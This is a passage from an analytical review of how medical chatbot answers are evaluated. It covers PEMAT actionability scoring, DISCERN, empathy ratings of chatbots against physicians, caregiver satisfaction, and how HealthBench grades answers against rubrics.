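Among the actionability items in the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) for printable materials, only items 24 and 25 have a "not applicable" option. AHRQ tells raters to score every other item 0 or 1. An answer without calculations, charts or tables therefore has five applicable items, so a single rater can give it only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

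A score of 75% does appear in *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Six diabetes specialists rated four chatbots' answers to 124 questions from a Chinese guide for patients. Median actionability was exactly 60% for ChatGPT-4.1, Claude 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and exactly 75% for ERNIE Bot 4.5 Turbo. Huang and colleagues conclude that only ERNIE Bot passed and suggest that its training may suit Chinese patients better.

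A simpler explanation is that the raters may have left out an item when scoring ERNIE Bot, since three out of five is 60% and three out of four is 75%. Tables or calculations in its answers would have increased the number of applicable items, not reduced it to four. If the raters left one out, all four chatbots may have earned the same three points. Item-level scores would show whether this happened, and any study that uses the tool should publish them.

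The other three medians are also hard to interpret. A clearly worded answer with no tool or picture scores exactly 60%, as B does. Claude's average was 60% with a standard deviation of zero across all 124 questions, as would happen if every answer failed the same two items. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of clear steps, but missing checklists and pictures could produce the same scores.

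#### Where the 70% mark comes from

AHRQ's instructions set no pass mark and say only that a higher score is better. The tool's developers used a cutoff of 70% to sort 12 leaflets and videos about colonoscopy and asthma inhalers for a test with 47 adults, but acknowledged that they had no empirical basis for that figure.

The test supported the actionability score. People correctly answered 76% of the questions about what to do after seeing materials that scored at least 70% for actionability, compared with 63% for the other materials. Average comprehension was nearly the same for materials above and below that mark for understandability, at 76% and 75%. All 47 adults had adequate health literacy, however, so the test provides little evidence about people who find leaflets hardest to use. It also did not measure whether people would follow the instructions.

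### The gap between understanding and acting

Several studies have found that chatbots' answers are much easier to understand than to act on. In *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (Hang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a physician and a senior nurse rated three chatbots' answers to 30 questions about oesophageal cancer. Median understandability was 80% and median actionability 60%. Hang and colleagues cite similar gaps in other studies, including one of head and neck cancer in which eight models had median understandability of at least 75% and median actionability of 40% or less.

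The gap between understandability and actionability was widest in *Large language models and child mortality* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Four chatbots answered the five most popular Google searches about each of five leading causes of death in young children, and four paediatricians rated the 100 answers. Median understandability was 77% and median actionability was 0%.

Other studies have found a smaller gap. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the three chatbots 20 questions about pulmonary contusion (a bruised lung). Median actionability was 80% for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 58.5% for Doubao. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026) asked four chatbots 33 dental questions in Turkish and found almost no gap.

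The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the chatbots in each study. The dental scores are means and the rest are medians.

| Study | Answers collected | Understandability | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality (Yang and colleagues) | September 2024 | 69–77% | 0–20% |
| Type 2 diabetes (Huang and colleagues) | July 2025 | 83–92% | 60–75% |
| Dental care (Ispir and colleagues) | February 2026 | 76–79% | 74–79% |
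| Oesophageal cancer (Hang and colleagues) | July 2026 | 67–85.5% | 50–67% |
| Pulmonary contusion (Xu and colleagues) | August 2026 | 73–83.5% | 58.5–80% |

### Why actionability scores vary so much

The choice of questions probably explains much of the near-zero result for child mortality. Only two of the 25 searches asked about treatment. Others included "When is world prematurity day", "Birth asphyxia meaning" and "Prematurity icd 10", which asks for a billing code. A good answer to the first is a date, which would earn no credit for naming an action. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious and that the models may struggle to turn medical knowledge into steps. Those explanations may be true, but we can't test them with these questions.

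The pulmonary contusion questions needed more practical answers. Patients asked which breathing exercises to do, when they could return to work and which symptoms should send them back to hospital. The oesophageal cancer set included some questions like these, but also had questions about whether the disease is hereditary and at what age it is most common.

Actionability scores also vary by model. Doubao scored lowest in both studies that tested it, although Hang and colleagues note that asking in English may have put it at a disadvantage. ChatGPT scored 60% on oesophageal cancer and 80% on pulmonary contusion a month later, but the versions (ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6), questions and raters all differed, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point rise came from the model.

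Differences in instructions are unlikely to explain the spread, because all five studies asked each question in a new chat and none told the chatbot to give steps. The results show what the chatbots do by default. Adding "tell me exactly what to do next" might produce a more actionable answer, but none of the studies tested that.

Ispir and colleagues' dental study offers the clearest evidence about scoring rules. It compared the standard "not applicable" rules with an earlier method that used a fixed denominator. For the same answers, the standard rules lowered mean actionability by 14.5 to 16.1 points, depending on the chatbot, which is about three times the gap between the best and worst chatbots. The same differences between chatbots were significant under both methods, so the choice of rule mainly affects whether scores reach a pass mark and how they compare between studies.

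The pulmonary contusion scores also may not follow the guide's scoring rules. Some of the reported quartiles are 71% and 43%, or five-sevenths and three-sevenths, which suggests that the rater counted all seven items for some answers. The guide allows that only when an answer contains both a calculation and a chart, table or diagram, which seems unlikely to be common in answers about pulmonary contusion.

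Two items can also account for much of the variation even when raters follow the rules. In the dental study, mean scores were close to 80%, or four items out of five, while the diabetes and oesophageal cancer medians were around 60%. A panel that is more generous about missing tools or pictures could produce that difference even if the instructions to patients were the same. One panel would have to rescore answers from several studies under the same rules to separate the effects of model, topic and scoring.

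### Using a leaflet checklist for chatbots

Shoemaker and colleagues state that PEMAT is only for printable and audiovisual materials and can't assess how easy a website is to use. Researchers who apply it to chatbots usually treat each answer as a short leaflet, which works reasonably well for a one-off answer but leaves out the rest of the conversation.

The checklist's main omission is follow-up questions, which earn no credit under any item. A careful pharmacist might ask, "Do you have kidney disease, and do you take a water tablet?" before advising on ibuprofen. A chatbot that replied with only this question would fail items 20 to 22 because it has not yet recommended anything, even though its next message might contain much safer advice than B. The oesophageal cancer set included the question "What stage is my esophageal cancer?", which no chatbot could answer without the patient's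 test results, so asking for them would be sensible.

Preparing answers for raters can also remove features that earn points on the checklist, such as the bold type and bullets that count as visual cues under item 12. Huang and colleagues removed this formatting before the specialists saw the answers, and Yang and colleagues converted theirs to plain text. This helps conceal which chatbot wrote an answer, but the raters did not see what a user would have seen.

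AHRQ also asks raters to consider each item from a patient's perspective, but the raters in all these studies were clinicians.

#### Clear instructions that are wrong

PEMAT does not measure accuracy. If B said "Try naproxen first" instead of "Try acetaminophen first", it would still score 60%. But naproxen is in the same drug class as ibuprofen and carries the same risks with lisinopril, so the advice would be bad. A rater who knew this could not deduct a point, because the instructions forbid raters to use prior knowledge of the subject.

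Real answers can also be easy to understand but potentially harmful. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 40 questions about eating and drinking with braces or clear aligners. Median understandability was 100% for all four versions, but two dentists found potentially harmful answers from every version except paid ChatGPT. Such answers were few, and the definition of harm included omissions as well as wrong instructions.

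In the pulmonary contusion study, ChatGPT's answers had a median actionability score of 80%, yet nine of the 20 had at least one content problem. Most of these problems were omissions. Xu and colleagues also found that some chatbot answers gave drug doses with no supporting evidence. Such doses can be dangerous because they are specific enough for a patient to follow.

The checklist also doesn't measure whether a patient can afford to follow the advice. "Book a physiotherapist for Monday and Thursday this week" is a clear instruction, but useless to someone who can't pay for the appointments or take time off work. An actionability score therefore needs a separate check that the advice is correct, safe and feasible. To check safety, Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan wrote down the key points of safe advice for each question before the dentists scored the answers.

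### Do checklists improve agreement between raters?

Advocates of checklists usually argue that narrow questions leave less room for disagreement than an overall impression does. Several of these studies also used the Global Quality Score, a single rating from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so we can compare the two approaches. The table gives intraclass correlation coefficients.

| Study | What the figure describes | Actionability | Understandability | Global quality |
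|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ispir and colleagues | Mean of three raters | 0.709 | 0.636 | 0.349 |
| Xu and colleagues | Single rater | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.622 |
| Hang and colleagues | Single rater | 0.851 | 0.836 | 0.858 |

The dental and pulmonary contusion studies support the defence. Converting the dental figures to a single rater lowers them to about 0.45 for actionability and 0.15 for global quality. The checklist clearly helped in the dental study, but one dentist's actionability score still predicted another's only weakly.

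In Hang and colleagues' oesophageal cancer study, agreement was as high on global quality as on either PEMAT score, so the checklist showed no advantage. In Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's braces study, the two dentists' agreement was high for global quality but only acceptable for actionability, the opposite of what defenders of the checklist would expect. Preparation may explain both results. Hang and colleagues trained their raters on every scale and had them practise on ten answers, while the dentists reviewed written definitions for each point on the global scale. Clear definitions and practice may improve agreement more than splitting a judgement into separate items.

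Some checklist items are also hard to judge consistently. When the developers tested the final items, two raters agreed on 82% of judgements on average, with a mean kappa of 0.57. Among the actionability items, agreement was lowest on item 20, which asks whether the material clearly identifies at least one action. Its kappa was 0.35, below the developers' cut-off of 0.40 for dropping items, but they kept it because it was central to actionability.

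Yang and colleagues reported only that the four paediatricians' scores did not differ significantly, which is weaker evidence of agreement. Two raters can disagree about every answer and still have the same average score if their differences cancel out. Studies should report an agreement statistic for each PEMAT score.

### DISCERN and information quality

Many of these studies pair PEMAT with DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire that measures the quality of written information about treatment. Eight items cover reliability, including whether the text identifies its sources, seven cover treatment choices, and the last is an overall rating. Raters score each item from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. DISCERN doesn't measure whether patients can understand the text or act on it.

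In the child-mortality study, the median total DISCERN score was 34. Yang and colleagues describe this as generally high reliability, although it falls in the bottom third of the possible range. Bing AI had the highest median, 42, mainly because it scored well on the reliability items, and the researchers highlight its citation of sources. Low scores on the treatment items are hard to interpret because so few of the searches asked about treatment. Huang and colleagues decided against using DISCERN for a similar reason: many of their diabetes questions were about daily life rather than choosing a treatment.

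A shorter "modified DISCERN" has five items, but researchers score it differently. Hang and colleagues scored each item 0 or 1, for a maximum of 5, while Xu and colleagues used 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25. Xu and colleagues discarded all the ratings from one physician who had used the 0-or-1 scale. The median of 4 in one study can't be compared directly with the median of 18 in the other, even though both papers call the measure mDISCERN.

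## Empathy and usefulness as rated by clinicians, patients and the public

Evaluators usually score empathy and usefulness by having people rate the answers, and the ratings depend on whom they ask and how they word the question. Leaflet checklists don't measure empathy or whether an answer helped the person who wanted it.

### Physicians' and ChatGPT's replies on a public forum

The best-known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly selected 195 questions that a physician had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. In December 2022, they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

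Three health professionals from a team of five judged each pair of replies, in random order and without knowing who had written which. They chose the better reply, then scored both from 1 to 5 on "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
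| Replies scoring at least 4 for empathy | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Share of judgements preferring this reply | 21.4% | 78.6% |

The empathy gap is most dramatic when expressed as a ratio (45.1% is 9.8 times 4.6%), but that ratio is sensitive to small changes. The 4.6% represents only nine of 195 physician replies, so a few more empathetic ones would have lowered the ratio a lot.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that they would probably be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began by saying sorry, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes and listed signs that needed medical attention. The raters gave the physician 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.67. On a question about a head injury, they scored the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's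 reply.

The physicians were volunteers writing short replies to strangers whose medical records they didn't have, so their replies may be a poor guide to how doctors write to their own patients. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that no patients rated the replies, that the raters were also co-authors, and that nobody had tested whether the one-item scales were valid. The raters also didn't score accuracy separately.

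*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) also compared physicians' Reddit replies with answers from two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in ten areas, including empathy. The physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings in every area except the use of references. GPT-5 received more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini did. The human replies again came from Reddit, so the same objection applies.

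### Pooled results from two reviews

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots and human staff. In 13 of them, raters scored at least one chatbot significantly higher than the human staff. Human staff scored higher in the other two, both about dermatology.

Thirteen studies reported enough data to pool, and the pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This measure divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores, so researchers can combine results from different scales. A value of 0.87 means a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

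The results behind that average ranged from −0.99, a large advantage for dermatologists, to 2.08, for replies to complaints that hospital patient relations officers would normally handle. The review's I² was 97%, which means that chance explains very little of the variation between studies. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, but given their reported spread, a similar new study could plausibly find anything from no difference to about 2.1.

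Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. None of the raters had asked the questions themselves, although some were patients standing in for the person who had. Only two studies used replies that clinicians wrote to their own patients with access to their records. Their estimates were −0.99 for dermatology and 0.48 for internal medicine, both below the pooled average, compared with 1.91 in the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but their results are consistent with the objection that forum replies make doctors seem less empathetic than they are.

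Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). They appraised the studies' quality in prose, without a formal risk-of-bias tool. Both reviews cover some of the same research, including the forum study, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Richter and colleagues also report the forum study's 9.8 as an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of percentages, and the odds ratio would be about 17.

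### What an empathy score records

Fourteen of the 15 studies in the larger review used unvalidated measures of empathy, mostly single questions. Some researchers asked about compassion, and others about consideration for the patient's perspective. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) rated replies to real questions from a German website on how "empathetic or friendly" they were, but a reply can be friendly without recognising that someone is frightened. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) note in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* that it is often unclear what researchers mean by "empathic AI" or how they assess it.

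Trained coders can instead look for particular acts. Carma Bylund and Gregory Makoul developed the Empathic Communication Coding System for medical consultations. Coders first look for an empathic opportunity, such as a patient mentioning a feeling, a difficulty or some progress. They then grade the clinician's response from 0, for ignoring or denying what the patient said, to 6, for sharing a similar feeling or experience.

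In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) used a simpler coding scheme for written replies. Eleven trained students scored 65 pairs of replies from the forum study for 13 elements, including validation of feelings, reassurance, praise for seeking help and signs of hurry.

A third approach is to ask patients about their own experience. The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure has ten items covering topics such as listening, understanding and shared decisions. Patients score each item from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total of 10 to 50.

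These methods would record different things about answer B, the plain-language reply about ibuprofen.

| Method | Who scores | Likely result for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| One-item rating | Any reader | One number, perhaps 2 or 3 out of 5, with no reason attached |
| 13 elements | Trained coders | No validation, reassurance or praise, but clear directions and advice to ask a pharmacist |
| Empathic Communication Coding System | Trained coders | Level 2 at most, or no score |
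| CARE | The patient | Credit for a clear explanation, but little basis for scoring how well the author listened |

The person asking about ibuprofen mentions back pain but doesn't say how they feel. A strict coder might find no empathic opportunity and leave B unscored. A coder who counts the pain as a difficulty would score B at level 2, because it responds to the pain only indirectly, by suggesting a painkiller. Adding "I'm sorry your back is hurting" would raise B to level 3 and earn credit for validation, without changing the medical advice.

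The choice of method may also affect whether clinicians or models appear more empathetic. One study in the larger review counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in dermatology chats. The dermatologists used more of this language overall than Google's Med-PaLM 2, although the model expressed compassion more often. The only study to use CARE compared neurologists with ChatGPT and found a difference of 1.38 points on the 10-to-50 scale, a standardised difference of 0.15, which is far below the pooled 0.87. However, it used only four patient emails, and CARE was designed to measure consultations, whereas these patients only read the replies.

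Coding replies for specific elements can suggest why readers find them empathetic. On a scale from 1 to 3, Ruben and colleagues' coders gave ChatGPT's replies 1.81 for validation and the physicians' 1.19. The largest gap was in signs of hurry, where the physicians scored 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. Together, the coded elements explained 62% of the variation in how empathetic readers found the physicians' replies, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. Either readers responded to something else in ChatGPT's replies, or the remaining variation was noise, since only a few people rated each version.

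### What went with caregivers' satisfaction

*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* examined which qualities of answers are associated with satisfaction among potential users. The researchers recruited 191 adults in the United States who cared for a child. They prepared 40 questions about common childhood infections, had medical experts check the questions, and had GPT-4o answer each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic.

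Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions, which produced 1,146 ratings in total. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions and on overall satisfaction. A regression estimated how strongly each dimension was associated with satisfaction when the other seven were held constant. It also adjusted for some caregivers giving higher scores than others.

| Dimension | What caregivers judged | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Agreement among caregivers |
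|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | How far the answer helped with the question, for example by guiding next steps | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 0.55 |
| Thoroughness | Detail and depth | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | How correct it seemed | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 0.64 |
| Readability and style | Tone, structure and formatting | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 0.48 |
| Credibility | How believable it seemed | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 0.50 |
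| Empathy and warmth | Empathy and care shown | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 0.38 |
| Clarity | Ease of understanding the content and reasoning | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 0.53 |
| Comprehensiveness | Breadth of topics covered | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 0.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.53 means that each extra point for usefulness was associated with 2.53 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. For a caregiver with a 50% chance of being very satisfied, one more point for usefulness would correspond to a chance of about 72%, and one more point for empathy to about 60%. Usefulness had the highest estimate and thoroughness the second highest, but their confidence intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain.

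Before seeing any answers, more than 80% of caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as highly important, and nearly half gave empathy low importance. Yet in the results, empathy and credibility had almost the same odds ratio. Empathy scores also varied more than the others, so a typical difference in empathy covers more points than a typical difference in accuracy. Comparing odds ratios per point may therefore understate how much empathy matters.

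Comprehensiveness had no significant association with satisfaction after the regression adjusted for the other dimensions. It may overlap with thoroughness. The written comments suggest another explanation, since the most common complaint was that an answer was too long or slow to reach the point. Almost as many comments were about too little detail. The caregivers who wrote these often wanted something specific, such as warning signs to watch for, a source or a reason for the advice. Several suggested a short first answer, with the option to ask for more.

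#### Disagreement about warmth

Caregivers disagreed more about empathy than about any other dimension. Empathy scored 0.38 on the agreement index in the table, which would be 1 if everyone gave an answer the same score and about 0 if the scores were evenly spread. In the comments, 118 praised an answer's tone, 77 complained that an answer was cold, and 37 found one too personal or insincere.

Some caregivers found warmth reassuring when they were worried. Others wanted it only when the question was not urgent, and 18 rejected any show of empathy from an AI. One of them called it "super fake", and another said familiar language made the information less believable. The average empathy score of 3.77 therefore includes ratings from both caregivers who wanted more warmth and those who wanted none. Many caregivers welcomed disclaimers in answers about doses or serious symptoms but found them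 patronising in answers about basic facts.

### Association and the halo effect

In the regression, caregivers who found an answer more useful also tended to be more satisfied with it, but this doesn't show that making an answer more useful would make them more satisfied. Usefulness and satisfaction are also close in meaning, so someone who calls an answer useful has nearly said that they are satisfied.

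The same person also gave all nine scores in one sitting, so a good first impression from a neat layout might have raised their scores for accuracy, usefulness and warmth. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were too closely correlated to be separate judgements.

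The researchers checked for overlap between the eight dimensions using the variance inflation factor, which rises as the other ratings become better at predicting a given one. All eight scored below 5. But a factor of 5 means that the other seven ratings explain 80% of the variation in the eighth, so this result rules out near-duplicates but not a substantial halo effect.

In *DiaGuide-LLM* (2025), Lundervold collected 1,810 ratings of answers that GPT-4o and health professionals gave to questions about diabetes. Scores for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy were also strongly correlated in this study. This could be a halo effect, or it may be that careful writers produce answers that are good in all three ways.

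Zhou (2026) offers some evidence that usefulness matters. People who tested two models for advice on caregiving found them similarly accurate but were more satisfied with the one that gave more practical recommendations. The answers may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of usefulness either.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding one sympathetic sentence to an answer and asking different people to rate each version. If accuracy scores rose, the increase would be a halo effect, because the facts would be the same. The caregivers' answers came in four randomly assigned styles, so comparing satisfaction between styles would also be informative, but the regression doesn't include style.

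### Where clinicians and lay raters differ

Clinicians and lay people don't always mean the same thing by empathy. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which lay people tended to define it by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians focused more on their own emotional experience. Their ratings may therefore differ.

Six of the 15 studies in the larger review had both clinicians and lay people or patients rate the answers. Neither group consistently favored AI answers more than the other did. In a study of lupus, an autoimmune disease, patients rated ChatGPT's English answers 1.32 points higher than rheumatologists' answers on an 11-point scale, while specialists rated them only 0.13 points higher. For Chinese answers, ChatGPT's advantage was larger among specialists (0.48 points) than among patients (0.18).

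Experts and caregivers can also agree overall while differing on particular qualities. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) asked both groups to judge answers about surgery for hypospadias, in which a boy's urethra opens in the wrong place. Their overall rankings of the five models correlated at 0.89, although five models are too few to estimate this precisely. The experts found no significant difference in source reliability between ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but the caregivers found a clear difference in the two models' empathy.

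Lay raters may also notice fewer differences between models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 forum questions. The physicians' scores differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters scored all three about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

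The groups in that study rated different qualities, so some of the contrast comes from the rating form. The lay raters were also few, young and mostly well educated. Still, lay ratings of trust can't replace a medical review of the answers. Patients in Barone and colleagues' study highly trusted some answers that experts had marked down for accuracy.

### What lay raters miss in emotional support

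*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay people can judge emotional support without help. GPT-5.6 answered nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, replying to each once as itself, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

The study looked for three kinds of reply. Suppose someone writes, "My doctor hasn't called because he thinks I'm making this up." A soothing reply would recognise that waiting is stressful, a reframing reply might suggest that the results aren't back yet, and an endorsing reply would agree that the doctor doesn't believe the patient. All three could sound kind, but an endorsing reply treats a guess about the doctor as fact and might discourage the patient from calling him.

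The friend and therapist roles both made the model more soothing. The friend role also led to more endorsement and less reframing, while the therapist role had the opposite effect. Ninety-four lay adults then rated a sample of the replies using a simplified version of the researchers' rubric. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

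The researchers compared these ratings with those of two clinically trained raters. Of the replies in which both trained raters saw endorsement, a majority of lay raters also saw it in 60%. The equivalent figure for soothing was 86%. Individual lay raters barely agreed about how much endorsement a reply contained (intraclass correlation 0.08). By the standard formula, averaging three such raters would raise the reliability to only 0.21.

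The 60% figure rests on 18 of 30 instances, so its confidence interval is wide (42% to 75%). The trained raters also agreed only modestly about endorsement (kappa 0.40). Endorsement can be right, as when someone has been treated badly. The lay raters judged replies to other people's problems, and the study didn't follow what happened to anyone afterwards. Still, its results show that evaluators can't tell from a high helpfulness rating whether a reply comforted someone or encouraged a mistaken belief.

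### Longer answers

ChatGPT's forum replies were four times as long as the physicians', so the raters may have rewarded length. Ayers and colleagues found that raters preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of judgements overall, 71.4% when the physician's reply was above the median length, and 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. Length appears to explain part of the preference, although physicians who wrote more may also have been more careful.

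Deliberately varying the length of answers gives stronger evidence. One study in the larger review asked medical students to rate full and brief ChatGPT answers to questions about breast reconstruction. The full answers scored significantly higher for empathy than answers from surgeons and other clinicians, but the brief ones did not. The study was small, so it can't rule out an advantage for brief answers. *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) controlled length by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply.

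A strict word limit can hide a real difference in empathy, because acknowledging someone's fear takes words. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) found that longer responses tended to be rated more compassionate, and it recommends thorough replies. Caregivers' complaints about long answers suggest this advice could backfire with people looking after a sick child.

Chi and colleagues' results show that length matters more for some behaviours than for others. After they adjusted for length, the difference in soothing between the friend and therapist roles was no longer reliable, but the difference in endorsement grew.

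Researchers could use answer B to test the effects of length and sympathy separately. One group would read B unchanged, a second would read it with "I'm sorry your back is hurting" added, and a third would read it with a neutral sentence of the same length added, such as "Pharmacies sell both of these medicines." If only the sympathetic sentence raised the empathy score, length alone could not be the cause.

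### Telling readers that an AI wrote the answer

Most studies hide who wrote each answer so that raters' opinions of AI don't affect the scores, but chatbot users normally know that an AI wrote the answer. Ruben and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by showing 1,454 people in the United States one of the forum questions and one reply. They told some readers the truth about who had written the reply and misled the others. These are the average empathy scores out of 5.

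| | Told a physician wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physicians' replies | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered its score by 0.35 if ChatGPT wrote it and by 0.25 if a physician did. The wording mattered more, since ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. When the labels were accurate, ChatGPT's replies still scored higher, at 3.30 compared with 2.58 for the physicians'.

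The label also lowered trust ratings by 0.36 for both kinds of reply, and information quality ratings by a smaller amount. The words were the same, so the lower quality ratings look like a halo effect. But a reader who can't check the facts might reasonably trust a physician more.

The sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain because Ruben and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or could not correctly say who had supposedly written the reply. The final sample had 978 people in the physician-label groups and 476 in the chatbot-label groups. If the groups started out equal, the chatbot-label groups lost far more people, and those who remained may have been unusual.

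Other experiments have found a larger effect. Howcroft and colleagues cite one on online emotional support in which people rated AI-assisted replies as more empathetic than human ones until they learned that AI had been involved.

People may also rate a model's answers highly but still prefer human help. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to real mental health questions. They did not mention AI beforehand. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful than those written by therapists, and neither group was good at telling the two apart. Yet 74% of participants said they would rather seek help from a human therapist.

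### Can a system without feelings be empathetic?

The Topol Review, a 2019 report on technology in Britain's National Health Service, described empathy as a human skill that AI cannot replicate. Howcroft and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the review, but whether the results bear on that claim depends on what empathy is.

Some researchers think that empathy requires feeling. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022) that better technology can't make a system without emotions empathic, because it can't share in a patient's distress. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023) that empathy comforts us partly because another person has chosen to spend limited time and emotional effort on us. On either view, a chatbot's empathy score measures only how closely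 its words resemble those of an empathic person.

*In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, puts more weight on the recipient. It argues that simulated empathy could still make people feel better, and that AI can express it without some of the biases that affect humans. It also acknowledges serious risks.

Rating scales can't settle this dispute because they measure expressed or perceived empathy, not the author's feelings. A doctor who pastes in a stock sentence of sympathy would get the same score as one who wrote it with real concern. Chatbots can be scored on both expressed and perceived empathy. The evidence is consistent with ChatGPT's replies sounding more empathetic than the forum physicians', but it doesn't show that ChatGPT has more empathy than doctors.

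The dispute still matters for measurement, because if part of empathy's value depends on a human author, readers should find the same words less comforting once they learn that a machine wrote them. Ruben and colleagues' readers scored replies lower when they were labelled as machine-written, but the drop was only about a third of the advantage ChatGPT gained from its wording. Evaluators who want to know how empathetic a chatbot will seem in real use should therefore tell raters that a chatbot wrote the answers.

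## Rubrics graded by language models

A rubric benchmark has a separate list of criteria for each question, whereas a checklist such as PEMAT applies the same items to every text. The separate lists let evaluators check for what a good answer to each particular question should contain. People would take too long to mark thousands of answers this way, so a language model usually does it.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

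The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. The users include patients and health professionals. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, notes that language models generated most of the HealthBench conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 HealthBench criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

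Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring:

1. Physicians write criteria for a conversation and give each one between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer contains, and negative criteria describe mistakes.
2. The model under test writes its answer.
3. A second model, the grader, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. This step repeats for every criterion.
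4. A program adds up the points for all the criteria that the answer met, including negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points.

Here is a short rubric of this kind for the ibuprofen question, with made-up points.

| Criterion | Quality | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or harm the kidneys when taken with lisinopril | Accuracy | +8 | Met | Met |
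| Names a safer painkiller to try first | Completeness | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about kidney disease or other medicines | Context | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Says that the risk depends on the dose and on how long the person takes ibuprofen | Uncertainty | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses words that most people without medical training know | Communication | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges that the person is in pain | Communication | +2 | Not met | Not met |
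| Sends the reader to a professional without saying what to do in the meantime | Completeness | −3 | Met | Not met |
| Says that the two drugs are safe together for everyone | Accuracy | −9 | Not met | Not met |

The positive points add up to 30. A earns 8 − 3 = 5 points, or 17%, and B earns 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 points, or 60%.

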